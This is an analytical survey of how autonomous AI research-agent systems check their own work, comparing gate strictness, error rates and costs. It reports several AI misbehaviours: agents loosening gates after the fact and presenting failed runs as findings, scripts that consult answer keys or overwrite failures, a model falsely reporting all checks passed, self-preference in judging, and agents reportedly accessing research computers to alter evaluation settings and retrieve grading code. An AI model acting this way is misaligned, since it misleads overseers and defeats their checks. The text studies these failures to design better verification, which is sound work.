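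Woo and colleagues publish a failure record from an early stage of one claim. The hypothesis concerned worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group of examples it handles worst. A method based on a fixed threshold reached 71.3%, compared with 78.6% for an existing method, so the hypothesis did not pass the gate. The system recorded two causes: the threshold broke down for small groups, and the predicted pattern disappeared when more than 5% of the labels were wrong. It sent the hypothesis back for redesign, with instructions to use a threshold that adapts to the data.

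The published record ends there. Suppose the new version reaches 80.1%. The claim then takes these steps into the paper:

1. A detector checks that the program computed the result from actual data and does not simply contain the number.
2. The gate passes, and the state file stores the result and the location of the evidence.
3. An evidence check labels the prediction "supported". The other possible labels are "partially supported", "refuted" and "inconclusive".
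4. The writing agent takes the values from the state file and writes: "An adaptive threshold raises worst-group accuracy from 78.6% to 80.1%."
5. A reviewer agent compares the numbers with the recorded values and the description of the method with the code. Any serious contradiction goes back for correction.

The state file constrains the paper less than this sequence suggests. The writing agent is supposed to take its numbers from the file, but it is a language model writing free text, and another language model checks its sentences. Inserting values automatically would prevent copying errors, but not other errors, such as omissions. In one run that Lee and colleagues inspected, Claude Opus 4.8 had defined 355 shared values for its paper and reported that every check had passed. It later found that a table listed only 17 of the method's 27 features.

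### What YouRA improved

Woo and colleagues compared YouRA with two other systems on ten research tasks from the MLR-Bench benchmark, running each system with three Claude models. Four AI judges scored the resulting papers out of ten, with access to the code, results and logs, shortened when necessary.

| | YouRA | AI Scientist V2 | MLR-Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score with Sonnet 4.5 | 4.20 | 3.62 | 3.10 |
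| Overall score with Opus 4.5 | 4.45 | 4.28 | 3.62 |
| Overall score with Sonnet 4.6 | 5.05 | 3.88 | 4.42 |
| Papers based on real data (of 30) | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Estimated genuine hallucinations | 317 | 298 | 429 |

YouRA had the highest overall score with every model, though it had different tools, a different token budget and GPT-5.2 as an additional model. Its initial ideas were no better than MLR-Agent's, so its advantage probably arose during the experiments and the writing.

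The ablations are more direct evidence for the state file. Replacing it with a short summary at each stage lowered the overall score by 1.13 points on average. With Sonnet 4.5, the judges complained about numbers that differed between sections and code that did not match the experiments in the paper. Removing the separate controller lowered the score by 1.12 points, and with the same model the judges found failed runs presented as completed findings and gates that the system had loosened after the fact. Woo and colleagues did not test a version that kept the state file but dropped the gates or the final fact review.

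Even the complete system was far from reliable, with a best average score of about five out of ten. The last row of the table totals the flags AI judges raised for invented results, methods and citations and for mathematical errors, corrected for false alarms. Humans checked 270 of the flags and confirmed 75%. YouRA's total works out to more than ten flags per paper, though several judges may have flagged the same fault, and it is statistically indistinguishable from AI Scientist V2's. The state file seems to help agents do more of the actual research, but there is no clear evidence that it makes their papers more truthful than the better competitor's.

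### What "validated" means in AutoResearch

*AutoResearch: Insight In, Hallucination Out*, published in August 2026, describes a system that looks for methods from one field that might solve a problem in another. At least two of three reviewer models must approve an idea before it can advance. Of the roughly 355 ideas that reached the queue in a week, about 22 led to experiments and 14 ended up "empirically validated".

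*AutoResearch* does not define that phrase. Its general rule is that a reviewer agent must find enough support for a conclusion in the logs and result files before the system accepts it. The reviewer receives the hypothesis, the plan, the evidence and the criteria, but not the reasoning of the agent that did the work. "Validated" therefore most likely means that the system's own reviewer accepted the system's own experiment. It does not mean that another team repeated the result, and it may not even mean that all 14 ideas worked, since *AutoResearch* counts a well-supported negative result as a valid outcome.

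The detailed examples show how much evidence the system required. In one, it took three steps to improve a method for matching satellite images with captions, and a retrieval score rose from 32.84 to 34.69. The second step added only 0.15 points, and *AutoResearch* does not report how much the score varies between random seeds. In another, the system predicted which passengers survived the *Titanic*. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 84.3%, above the target of 83%, so the system recommended expanding the work. It had judged each change by the same score, so part of the gain may be luck.

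The system does seem able to stop without a positive result. When its scores for classifying tweets about disasters levelled off at 0.805, below the target of 0.835, it ended the work and kept the negative result.

### Accurate reports of bad experiments

A claim can match its records and still be false. In another *AutoResearch* experiment, a program had to multiply two large matrices in under 200 milliseconds. The first measurements met the limit, and a paper could have quoted them accurately. But the system had recorded processor time, which adds up the work of all the cores, when it should have recorded elapsed time. If eight cores each work for 3 milliseconds, for example, the processor time is 24 milliseconds, although the user waits only about 3.

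The wrong number was in the log, so a provenance check would have passed it. The system detected the error only because the measurements varied too much to meet the stability requirement. After correcting the method, it measured 3.4 milliseconds. If the faulty measurements had been stable, they would have met the criteria for speed, accuracy and stability.

The same problem could affect the worst-group accuracy claim. If both numbers came from a single training run, the gain of 1.5 points might be chance, but the claim would still match the state file. A single file can make such a mistake harder to notice, because the tables, text and abstract all repeat the same wrong value. A ledger shared by many agents, such as the one that 936 research agents kept for twelve weeks, has the same limitation.

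When experiments are smaller, a larger share of positive findings is false, even if every paper reports its data accurately. Suppose agents test 100 ideas, of which ten work, and each useless idea has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the test detects 80% of the good ideas, eight good ones and an average of 4.5 useless ones pass, so 64% of the positive findings are true. If a smaller experiment detects only 20% of the good ideas, two good ones and still 4.5 useless ones pass, so only 31% of the positive findings are true. Codex's low rate of fabrication is therefore weak evidence that its conclusions are right.

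Leaving out failed attempts has a similar effect. Across its 30 benchmark runs, YouRA gave up on a hypothesis or a whole research question 86 times, and 81 of those times it went back to choosing a new question. That makes almost four attempts per paper. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one of four will pass about 19% of the time. The state file preserves the earlier failures, but the fact review, as described, doesn't specifically check that the paper mentions them.

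Conversely, a paper's conclusion can be true even when its records contradict its account of the evidence. The paper that claimed 87 benchmarks might have reached the right conclusion from the 20 that were run. Readers would still overestimate the strength of the evidence, and anyone trying to repeat the study would look for 67 tests that aren't in the files.

A plan written before the results are known helps with both problems. A reviewer can judge whether the experiment is large enough before anyone uses computing time on it, and can later see which planned parts are missing from the paper. Lee and colleagues required such plans along with training logs and a record of attempted work, but 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files.

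## A twelve-week experiment with 936 research agents

Most of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested failed to keep the files supporting their papers. In a much larger experiment, agents did keep such files, so other agents could check far more than the text. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors from alphaXiv, MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and elsewhere describe it in the November 2026 preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents published 936 studies. Maier (2026) summarizes the preprint in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* and concludes that the agents checked one another's work reliably when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas.

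### One server, 229 chat rooms and a ledger

The experiment began with one laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35. The people who ran the laboratories supplied hardware, budgets and research topics, but had to leave coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Topics included solar physics and checks of medical studies, according to Avi Blizovsky (2026) in the Hebrew science magazine Hayadan. But most experiments trained or examined downloadable language models that are small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters. Agents could check the results of these experiments by running code.

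The agents exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had opened themselves. They did their exploratory work in these rooms and in their drafts. Finished studies went to a preprint server the organisers had built for the experiment. Schmidgall had helped design an earlier server of this kind, which *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) presented as a way for groups of agents to build on one another's reports.

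Each study included code, raw data and a record of where its numbers came from. Together, these records formed a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to output files. The ledger made claims traceable, but Maier mentions no check that a study had to pass before an agent could post it. The server was therefore a weaker kind of verified record than the Lean library or Danus's graph of facts. One laboratory started a journal with stricter requirements, the *Journal of Agent Research*, but only in the final week.

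### Corrections and negative results

Maier reports that several good habits arose without anyone imposing them. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents made 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing a result. The informal stage probably helped, since an agent can withdraw an announcement before other studies rely on it. But the count does not measure how well the agents found their own mistakes, because the number they missed is unknown.

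The agents also published many negative results. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, and agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. It is unclear whether the organisers or the agents introduced equal credit, so the agents may not have developed this habit entirely on their own.

Other organisers impose such norms from the start. *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) describes MoltJournal, a preprint server that enforces five rules in software. Agents earn the right to publish there only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate.

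### What reviewers miss when they only read the paper

The *Journal of Agent Research* handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its referees read only the text. When the journal ran out of credit for them, the agent that served as editor looked at the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious problem in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
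- A prompt gave the model the very functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

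In a separate test, the text-only referees reviewed 16 flawed drafts and 16 corrected versions. They caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones. If half of all submissions were flawed, an objection would raise the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 52% (11/21). The corrected papers disclosed the limitation, so the objections may have described them accurately, but they were nearly useless for deciding which papers to admit. The editor concluded that these referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

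Running code made the referees' comments much more useful. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that the agents had deposited:

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the main conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees' labels were therefore somewhat informative, but about half of the major criticisms did not overturn the conclusion. A text-only referee can suggest what to test, and running the script can then show whether the objection matters. Several of the 77 criticisms may concern the same paper, so they don't show how many studies were wrong.

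These results seem at odds with the study's finding that agents reproduced every claim they tested when they recomputed headline results from the saved output files. But such an audit checks only where a number came from, so it would still pass the inflated score from a script that overwrites failed attempts. The guest editor's scripts could also test whether the same data supported the conclusion.

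The agents often drew wrong conclusions from correct numbers. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. Suppose a method raises accuracy from 60% to 65%, and an agent tests the old and new versions on separate sets of 100 questions. The difference has a standard error of almost seven points, so it will fail to reach significance about nine times in ten. An agent that then reports "no effect" is wrong. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

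### An independent test with planted errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured the benefit of tools under more controlled conditions. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and tested twelve AI review systems. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the papers either in a single call or as a coding agent that could run programs and fetch other papers. Both versions had essentially the same reviewing instructions. On the astrophysics papers, they found these shares of the planted errors:

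| Type of error | Single call | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | 79.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 55.0% | 71.4% |
| Citations | 20.9% | 26.7% |
| General issues | 58.1% | 55.6% |
| All types | 53.3% | 61.0% |

Tools helped most with errors that a program could check for, and did not help with general issues such as a conflict between the methods and the results. There were only about 45 errors of each type, so the differences for individual types are uncertain. The choice of model mattered more. With a one-sentence prompt and no tools, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of all the errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

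Text-only reviewers did much better here than in the agents' journal, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. The reviewers probably did better because many of the planted errors contradicted something else in the paper, such as percentages that added up to more than 100, and a careful reader can spot those. The coding agent used its programs to check what the papers said and did not repeat any experiments, so this test gives little evidence about faults hidden in the code.

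Such faults also occur in papers written by people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals, describes a brain research paper that reported 1,000 random repetitions of a test. An AI reviewer that opened the code found 68 fixed repetitions instead, one for each brain region.

### How the researchers measured novelty

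Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues compared the agents' work with human research in two ways. For the broader comparison, they matched 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months and removed the authors' names. Two Gemini models then rated the full texts on a ten-point scale. Maier gives these differences:

| Quality | Agents' score minus humans' score |
| --- | --- |
| Claims match the evidence | +2.08 |
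| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) accordingly describes the agents' research as more rigorous than human research but with far fewer new concepts. However, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, though the difference was not significant. Replications are less novel by design, so the first laboratory's work may have lowered the agents' novelty score while it raised their score for rigour.

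The choice of raters is a bigger problem. The researchers also tested 21 text-only AI judges, and every one failed a sanity check that used text with its words scrambled. If the two Gemini raters have a similar weakness, a novelty gap of 0.39 points is too small to mean much. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* adds that novelty ratings predict poorly whether an idea will work. Such ratings also cannot reveal a loss of variety, because each of a hundred similar papers may look new when a rater reads it alone.

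The other comparison covered continual learning, which is about teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. This was the agents' largest research topic. The researchers set 125 agent studies against 166 human papers that leading conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026:

| | Agent studies | Human papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
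| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built, and stopped there. Even when agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

This gap is much larger, but conferences had already selected the human papers in a way that favours new ideas. Suppose conferences accept half of the submissions that introduce something new and 5% of the rest. If 90% of the accepted papers introduce something new, then only about 47% of the submissions did. The agents, at 20%, would still be well behind, but the gap would shrink from 70 percentage points to 27. Selection also affects the second row, because researchers rarely get a paper accepted for a fix that failed, whereas the agents published their failures.

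### Whether strict checking held back new ideas

The experiment cannot show whether these results arose because agents that had to account for every number avoided risky ideas. None of the comparisons that Maier describes involves agents working without the ledger or the reviews.

The journal probably didn't cause the many null results and few new methods, because it opened in the last week, when most of the studies must already have been finished or under way. The ledger and the equal credit for negative results could have had more influence. If showing that something fails earns as much credit as inventing something that works, an agent can earn it with less work by running another diagnosis. This would explain both patterns, but nobody has tested it.

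Some evidence suggests that a check can narrow a search. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes how research agents settle on a small set of changes that reliably raise the score used during the search, even when the underlying system has not improved. But this is a danger of numerical targets. The ledger has no target and accepts disappointing numbers as readily as good ones.

Agents also produce few new ideas in quite different settings. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) manually reviewed solutions to AI development tasks and found that only three of 252, produced by seven models, went clearly beyond known approaches. Those agents were trying to raise their scores but had no ledger or community of reviewers. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough.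 They still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. Both results suggest that the models themselves are the cause, though both settings had some checks.

Another possible cause is that agents follow one another. In controlled trials, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues found that agents who saw each other's scores crowded around an early leader. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) reports a similar effect on what agents read. When the experimenters randomly assigned papers an initial popularity, agents chose the "popular" ones far more often. Rankings and citation counts could therefore reduce a community's variety, whatever its standard of proof. Popularity did not lead to deep lines of work, since chains of citations among the 936 studies were no longer than expected by chance.

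The topics matter too, since the operators chose them and experiments on small language models lend themselves to measuring weaknesses. By contrast, *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes a community of agents that worked on mathematics and chose their own directions without a coordinator. On five problems, the agents found results new to the literature, including arrangements of 604 equal spheres in eleven dimensions that all touch a central one. They supplied theorems explaining how their constructions work, and Wesley released the proofs and the code for checking them. Strictly checkable work can therefore be new, at least when the problem is well defined and a better answer is easy to recognise.

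In the 936-agent study, the closest thing to a natural comparison is between the first laboratory, which followed a structured process, and the other 34. If a strict process suppresses new ideas, the first laboratory's papers should score lower on novelty. But that laboratory also started earlier and worked on replications, so even a clear difference would have several possible explanations.

A proper test would assign the ledger and reviews to laboratories at random, keep the models and topics the same, and have human experts judge the results. Even 35 laboratories might be too few, because if the share of novel studies typically varied by 15 percentage points between laboratories, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Since agents could check most of these results by running code, the findings might not apply to fields such as biology, where repeating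 an experiment can take months.

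## How strict the check should be, compared across the cases

The 936 research agents could publish a study before it was checked, while the textbook project checked every change before it entered the library. Either choice can be right, depending on how often proposals are sound and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### What a stricter gate gains and loses

Let *p* be the share of proposals that are sound, *a* the share of faulty proposals that the gate admits (false acceptance) and *b* the share of sound proposals that it turns away (false rejection). The sound share of accepted work follows from the same formula as for the AI co-mathematician's reviewers:

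*p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

If one proposal in ten is sound, two gates might compare as follows for every 1,000 proposals:

| Gate | *a* | *b* | Sound work accepted | Faulty work accepted | Sound share of accepted work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 5% | 20% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Strict | 1% | 50% | 50 | 9 | 85% |

The strict gate keeps out 36 more faulty proposals but loses 30 more good ones. To weigh these against each other, let *c* be the cost of checking one proposal, *R* the cost of repairing a fault after it has entered the record, and *L* the value lost when the gate rejects a sound idea. The average cost per proposal is

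*c* + (1 − *p*)*aR* + *pbL*.

With subscript 1 for the lenient gate and 2 for the strict one, the strict gate is cheaper if

(1 − *p*)(*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>)*R* > *p*(*b*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>)*L* + (*c*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>).

In the example, the strict gate is worthwhile when 0.036*R* exceeds 0.03*L* plus the extra cost of checking. If both checks cost the same, a late repair must cost more than 83% as much as a lost idea. If the strict check costs more by 5% of *L*, a late repair must cost more than 2.2 times as much as a lost idea, because every proposal incurs the extra cost.

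The share of sound proposals matters even more. With equal checking effort, the strict gate becomes worthwhile at *R* = 0.08*L* when 1% of proposals are sound, but only at *R* = 7.5*L* when half are. Gates should therefore loosen as agents improve at a task. For example, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) dropped basic charts from their evaluation in *We tried to automate Epoch* because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, and the research group Epoch AI now partly automates that task. On the harder tasks, the best models met 65% of the criteria on average, and a person would have had to revise or reject every result.

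Repairing a fault late takes more work when other items depend on it. Suppose repairing one item sets a project back a tenth as much as losing an idea, and each item that depends on it adds the same setback. The strict gate in the example is then worthwhile once eight later items depend on a typical fault.

A separate exploratory workspace lowers *L* because agents can return to a rejected idea. If they later recover two thirds of the sound ideas that the strict gate rejected, the gate becomes worthwhile at *R* = 0.28*L* instead of 0.83*L*. However, agents can also return to faulty ideas, and each new attempt is another chance for those ideas to pass, as in the AI co-mathematician.

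### The eight systems side by side

The table uses Danus as the example of shared memory and YouRA as the example of a paper-writing system.

| System | What agents explore | What counts as verified | Who or what checks | When | Feedback | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor's browser | Code on a shared branch | A repaired snapshot (proposed, not tried) | Compiler, tests and a repairing agent | Before release | Compiler errors, workers' handoffs | The published code did not compile |
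| Arbor | One change per hypothesis | The current best program | A held-out test | Before each merge | Development scores and lessons in the tree | Small tests can admit lucky changes |
| Textbook in Lean | Proofs in separate worktrees | The main library | Lean and two reviewer agents | Before each merge | Compiler errors, reviews, issues | Valid proofs of the wrong statements |
| AI co-mathematician | Proof attempts and computer searches | Finished reports | Reviewer agents, who must all approve | Before a report counts as finished | Critiques and warnings | Flawed proofs pass after repeated revision |
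| Stellar Colosseum | Rival proof strategies | A complete proof | Reviewer agents | Before planning, after each section and at the end | Objections and failed drafts | Unusual ideas can drop out during merging |
| Danus | Claims, plans and dead ends | The fact graph | A fresh verifier agent | Before each fact enters | Objections, dead ends, removal of dependent facts | An error in a cited publication got in |
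| YouRA | Hypotheses and experiments | Results in the state file and claims in the paper | Programs and language models | After each stage and after writing | Causes of failure, instructions for redesign | Papers still contain invented claims |
| 936 research agents | Ideas in chat rooms and drafts | Published studies with a ledger | Other agents, best when they run code | Mostly after publication | Corrections and criticism | Wrong conclusions from correct numbers |

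Many of the differences come from how much work a check takes. Lean checks a proof automatically, so the textbook project could check every change. Arbor's held-out test for BrowseComp has six times as many questions as its development test, so Arbor runs it only on candidates that have already done well in development. In the example above, a lenient first check would leave 125 of 1,000 proposals for the strict one. If the two checks made independent errors, 99% of the proposals that passed both would be sound, but only 40 of the 100 sound proposals would pass.

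Agents usually fixed faults in Cursor's code within a few commits, while a strict rule stopped hundreds of workers at once, so a late check suits that case better. A paper is harder to correct once people have read and used it, so under the model, a strict check before publication is better. Paper-writing systems check less strictly than that, presumably because a thorough check means repeating the experiments.

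Of these cases, proofs have the most steps that depend on earlier ones, so Danus and the textbook project both check early. The server used by the 936 agents was far more lenient, but chains of citations between its studies were short, so a false claim could affect fewer later studies.

A final check is still needed even when the parts were checked early. Liu and colleagues point out that turning a graph of facts into a readable paper creates new claims, such as shortened steps and links between facts that do not quite fit together. Danus therefore sends the whole manuscript back through its verifier.

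### Leaving room for weak ideas

Judges have little evidence to use at a gate placed at the very start. *Autonomous Research Agents* explains that nobody can yet check whether a newly proposed hypothesis is true, so judges rate how new and plausible it sounds. Both *a* and *b* are therefore likely to be high at this stage.

Trying different approaches is one way to cope with that uncertainty. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, measured how much variety matters in 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a collection of 75 machine-learning competitions. They recorded which type of model each agent planned to train in its first ideas, up to five per task, and calculated the entropy

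*H* = −Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *q*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of ideas that use type *i*. An agent that spreads its ideas evenly over eight types has an entropy of 3 bits.

Agents with more varied ideas, measured by entropy, tended to win more medals (correlation 0.57). But the language models fell into two groups, and the stronger group had both more varied ideas and more medals, so the correlation may partly reflect the models' general ability.

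A controlled experiment on 22 of the competitions gives better evidence. The normal agents were told to vary their ideas and move from simple to complex ones. The researchers removed those instructions for the other agents and told them to propose similar ideas. The share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

About half of this loss came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The less varied agents repeatedly tried to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other ideas, so variety helped partly because agents could not carry out every idea they had. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as agents get better at programming, and variety to matter more for exploring possible solutions.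 They also caution that the changed instructions may have had other effects.

The experiment varied how different the ideas were and did not test a gate. It still suggests that strict early screening is risky, because a gate that admitted only the most plausible approach might have chosen T5 every time. The results in *FML-bench* (2025) also favour breadth. A system that briefly explored many directions ranked first on four of eight research tasks, while one that used the same language model to explore fewer directions in more depth ranked first on two. The systems differ in other ways, so breadth may not be the cause.

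Agents' ideas already lack variety, so there is little room to reduce it further. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), AI-generated ideas were 7.5% less broad than human papers in the same research areas (0.554 compared with 0.599). Ideas from different language models also overlapped, with a breadth of 0.570, so running several models recovers only part of the difference. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), systems built to carry out a whole research project proposed the most feasible ideas of the methods compared, but one of them, The AI Scientist, also proposed the least original ideas when it ran on GPT-5.4.

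A strict rule for each merge can narrow a search further. Every Arbor executor starts from the current best program. If an idea needs two changes and the first lowers the score on its own, an executor must make both at once, because Arbor would not merge the first alone. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that Arbor works best with small, concrete refinements and is less reliable when progress needs a new formulation of the problem.

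*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that became more cautious when its ideas failed, and proposes two remedies. Every *k*-th attempt should use a mechanism the agent has not tried, even if it will probably fail, and the agent should develop several competing "champions" in parallel. Both proposals come from a single run and remain untested. Danus already runs half of its workers at a lower reasoning effort, because they add variety and produce shallower but useful results.

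Early criticism can help if it leads to revision. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that a more varied group of critics made the final proposals more feasible, though GPT-4 was the only judge. Further rounds of criticism soon stop helping, and the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that three are often enough.

### Experiments that loosen or remove the gate

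None of the eight projects reports a controlled run with only its gate removed, but some related systems do. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for planning problems such as scheduling operations in a hospital. Its gate becomes stricter as a solution improves. While a schedule breaks known constraints, a revision can pass if it reduces the violations. Once the schedule is valid, revisions must not break any constraint that the gate can check.

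On six hard tasks, the full system passed five. It passed two without the gate and none without a separate agent that searches for overlooked requirements. These results probably exaggerate the effect of removing either part. The full system passed only 12 of all 34 hard tasks, so a random set of six would include five or more of its successes only about 1% of the time. Ma and colleagues also reused the full system's original results and made new runs only for the reduced versions, so any lucky passes by the full system still counted. They describe the comparison as diagnostic.

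In MemGuard's broader tests, removing the admission check lowered success rates, but removing the management of stored memories lowered them more. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to duplicate, outdated and conflicting records that stayed active. An admission check cannot prevent a record from becoming outdated after it is stored.

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) tested the gate of an agent that searches software for security flaws, with the analysis planned in advance. The gate combined a language model that verified findings with a set of fixed acceptance rules. In 40 runs, the verifier rejected 29 findings as false alarms, and the fixed rule for rejecting findings never took effect. The verifier also restored three of five real findings that a simpler filter had wrongly rejected. A second check can therefore reduce false rejections as well as false acceptances,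 if it can reverse the first check's decisions.

Other experiments vary how strict the check is. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that builds verifiers for agents' work. Without the component that turns rules and evidence into verdicts, the agent wrote more conditions for a candidate to meet and rejected more correct candidates. On a benchmark of customer conversations, its score for judging candidates correctly fell from 0.787 to 0.250, well below the 0.563 that an ordinary coding agent scored. On a programming benchmark, removing the same component lowered the score by only 0.032.

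Adding conditions, like adding reviewers who must all approve, raises the risk of rejecting sound work. Twenty conditions that each reject 3% of sound work would together reject 46% of it, if their errors are independent.

Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers. On 28 papers with code, leaving out the step that runs the code raised the rate at which the system wrongly marked claims as supported from 6.5% to 8.0% and lowered the share of claims it covered from 80.0% to 76.8%. Leaving out the check of experimental design increased the number of claims covered, but wrongly supported claims rose from 6.8% to 12.7%.

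A strict check will also admit bad work if it tests the wrong thing. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents dealt with faults in running services, and 2,129 of 3,000 attempts passed an outcome check. A second check, for safety, rejected 990 of those, or 47%. On one task, all 150 attempts achieved the right outcome, but 135 failed the safety check.

### Independence and protection from the agents

The model treats *a* as a fixed property of the gate, but *a* also depends on who does the checking. In an example from *VERAS*, an agent had to schedule 36 operations in rooms that shared a single robotic instrument. Neither the agent's program nor its own check enforced the rule that only one room could use the instrument at a time, so an impossible schedule passed.

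Suppose 30% of faulty proposals come from a misunderstanding that the proposer and the checker share, and the checker misses 5% of the other faults. The checker then accepts 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 33.5% of faulty proposals. In the lenient example, the share of accepted work that is sound falls from 64% to 21%. Even if the checker caught every other fault, that share would rise only to 23%. More checks by the same agent therefore help little, but a checker that reads the task afresh could help a great deal.

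Checking with a different language model can also reduce shared errors. According to a discussion of *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, judging an answer often means answering the question again and comparing. Two copies of a model tend to give the same answer, so one is likely to approve the other's mistake. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that models preferred their own output to better human work. A gate run by such a model would tend to keep the worse version when choosing between the two.

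Agents can also misread their own mistakes as results. In one of Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer that only compared the report with the logs would have found that the number of failures was correct.

Agreement between separate agents doesn't guarantee independent evidence. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), sixteen agents searched for promising materials in very different ways, and their reported search volumes varied almost fiftyfold. According to the study, stable conclusions don't show that the data are independent. If all the agents rely on the same faulty database entry, their agreement cannot reveal the fault.

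The short summaries that shield YouRA's controller from the working agent's own account may also hide evidence. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) measured how verdicts changed when judges saw an abstracted version of an agent's run. On two benchmarks, a language model judging directly changed 41.3% of its correct rejections to approvals. A judge that could ask for more evidence had the highest false rejection rate, 13.1%. It is probably safest to give the checker the original files and logs but hide the agent's arguments.

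Even an independent gate is useless if agents can alter it. According to OpenAI, some of its agents gained access to the company's research computers in July 2026, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Limits built into the agents' tools, as in Danus, therefore protect a gate better than the instructions Arbor relies on. Grading code and test data can also stay on a machine the agents cannot reach.

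A program can also apply the final rule more reliably than a language model. *FactReview* normally uses a program to apply its decision rules. When a model was given the complete rules and applied them instead, wrongly supported claims rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, and the share of the papers' real problems that were found fell from 76.4% to 71.3%.

Whoever runs a gate can measure its reliability by submitting known faulty and known sound work without telling the checker. A strict gate needs a large trial, because even if it catches all *n* planted faults, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore requires about 300 planted faults, all of them caught, and they have to resemble the faults that agents produce.
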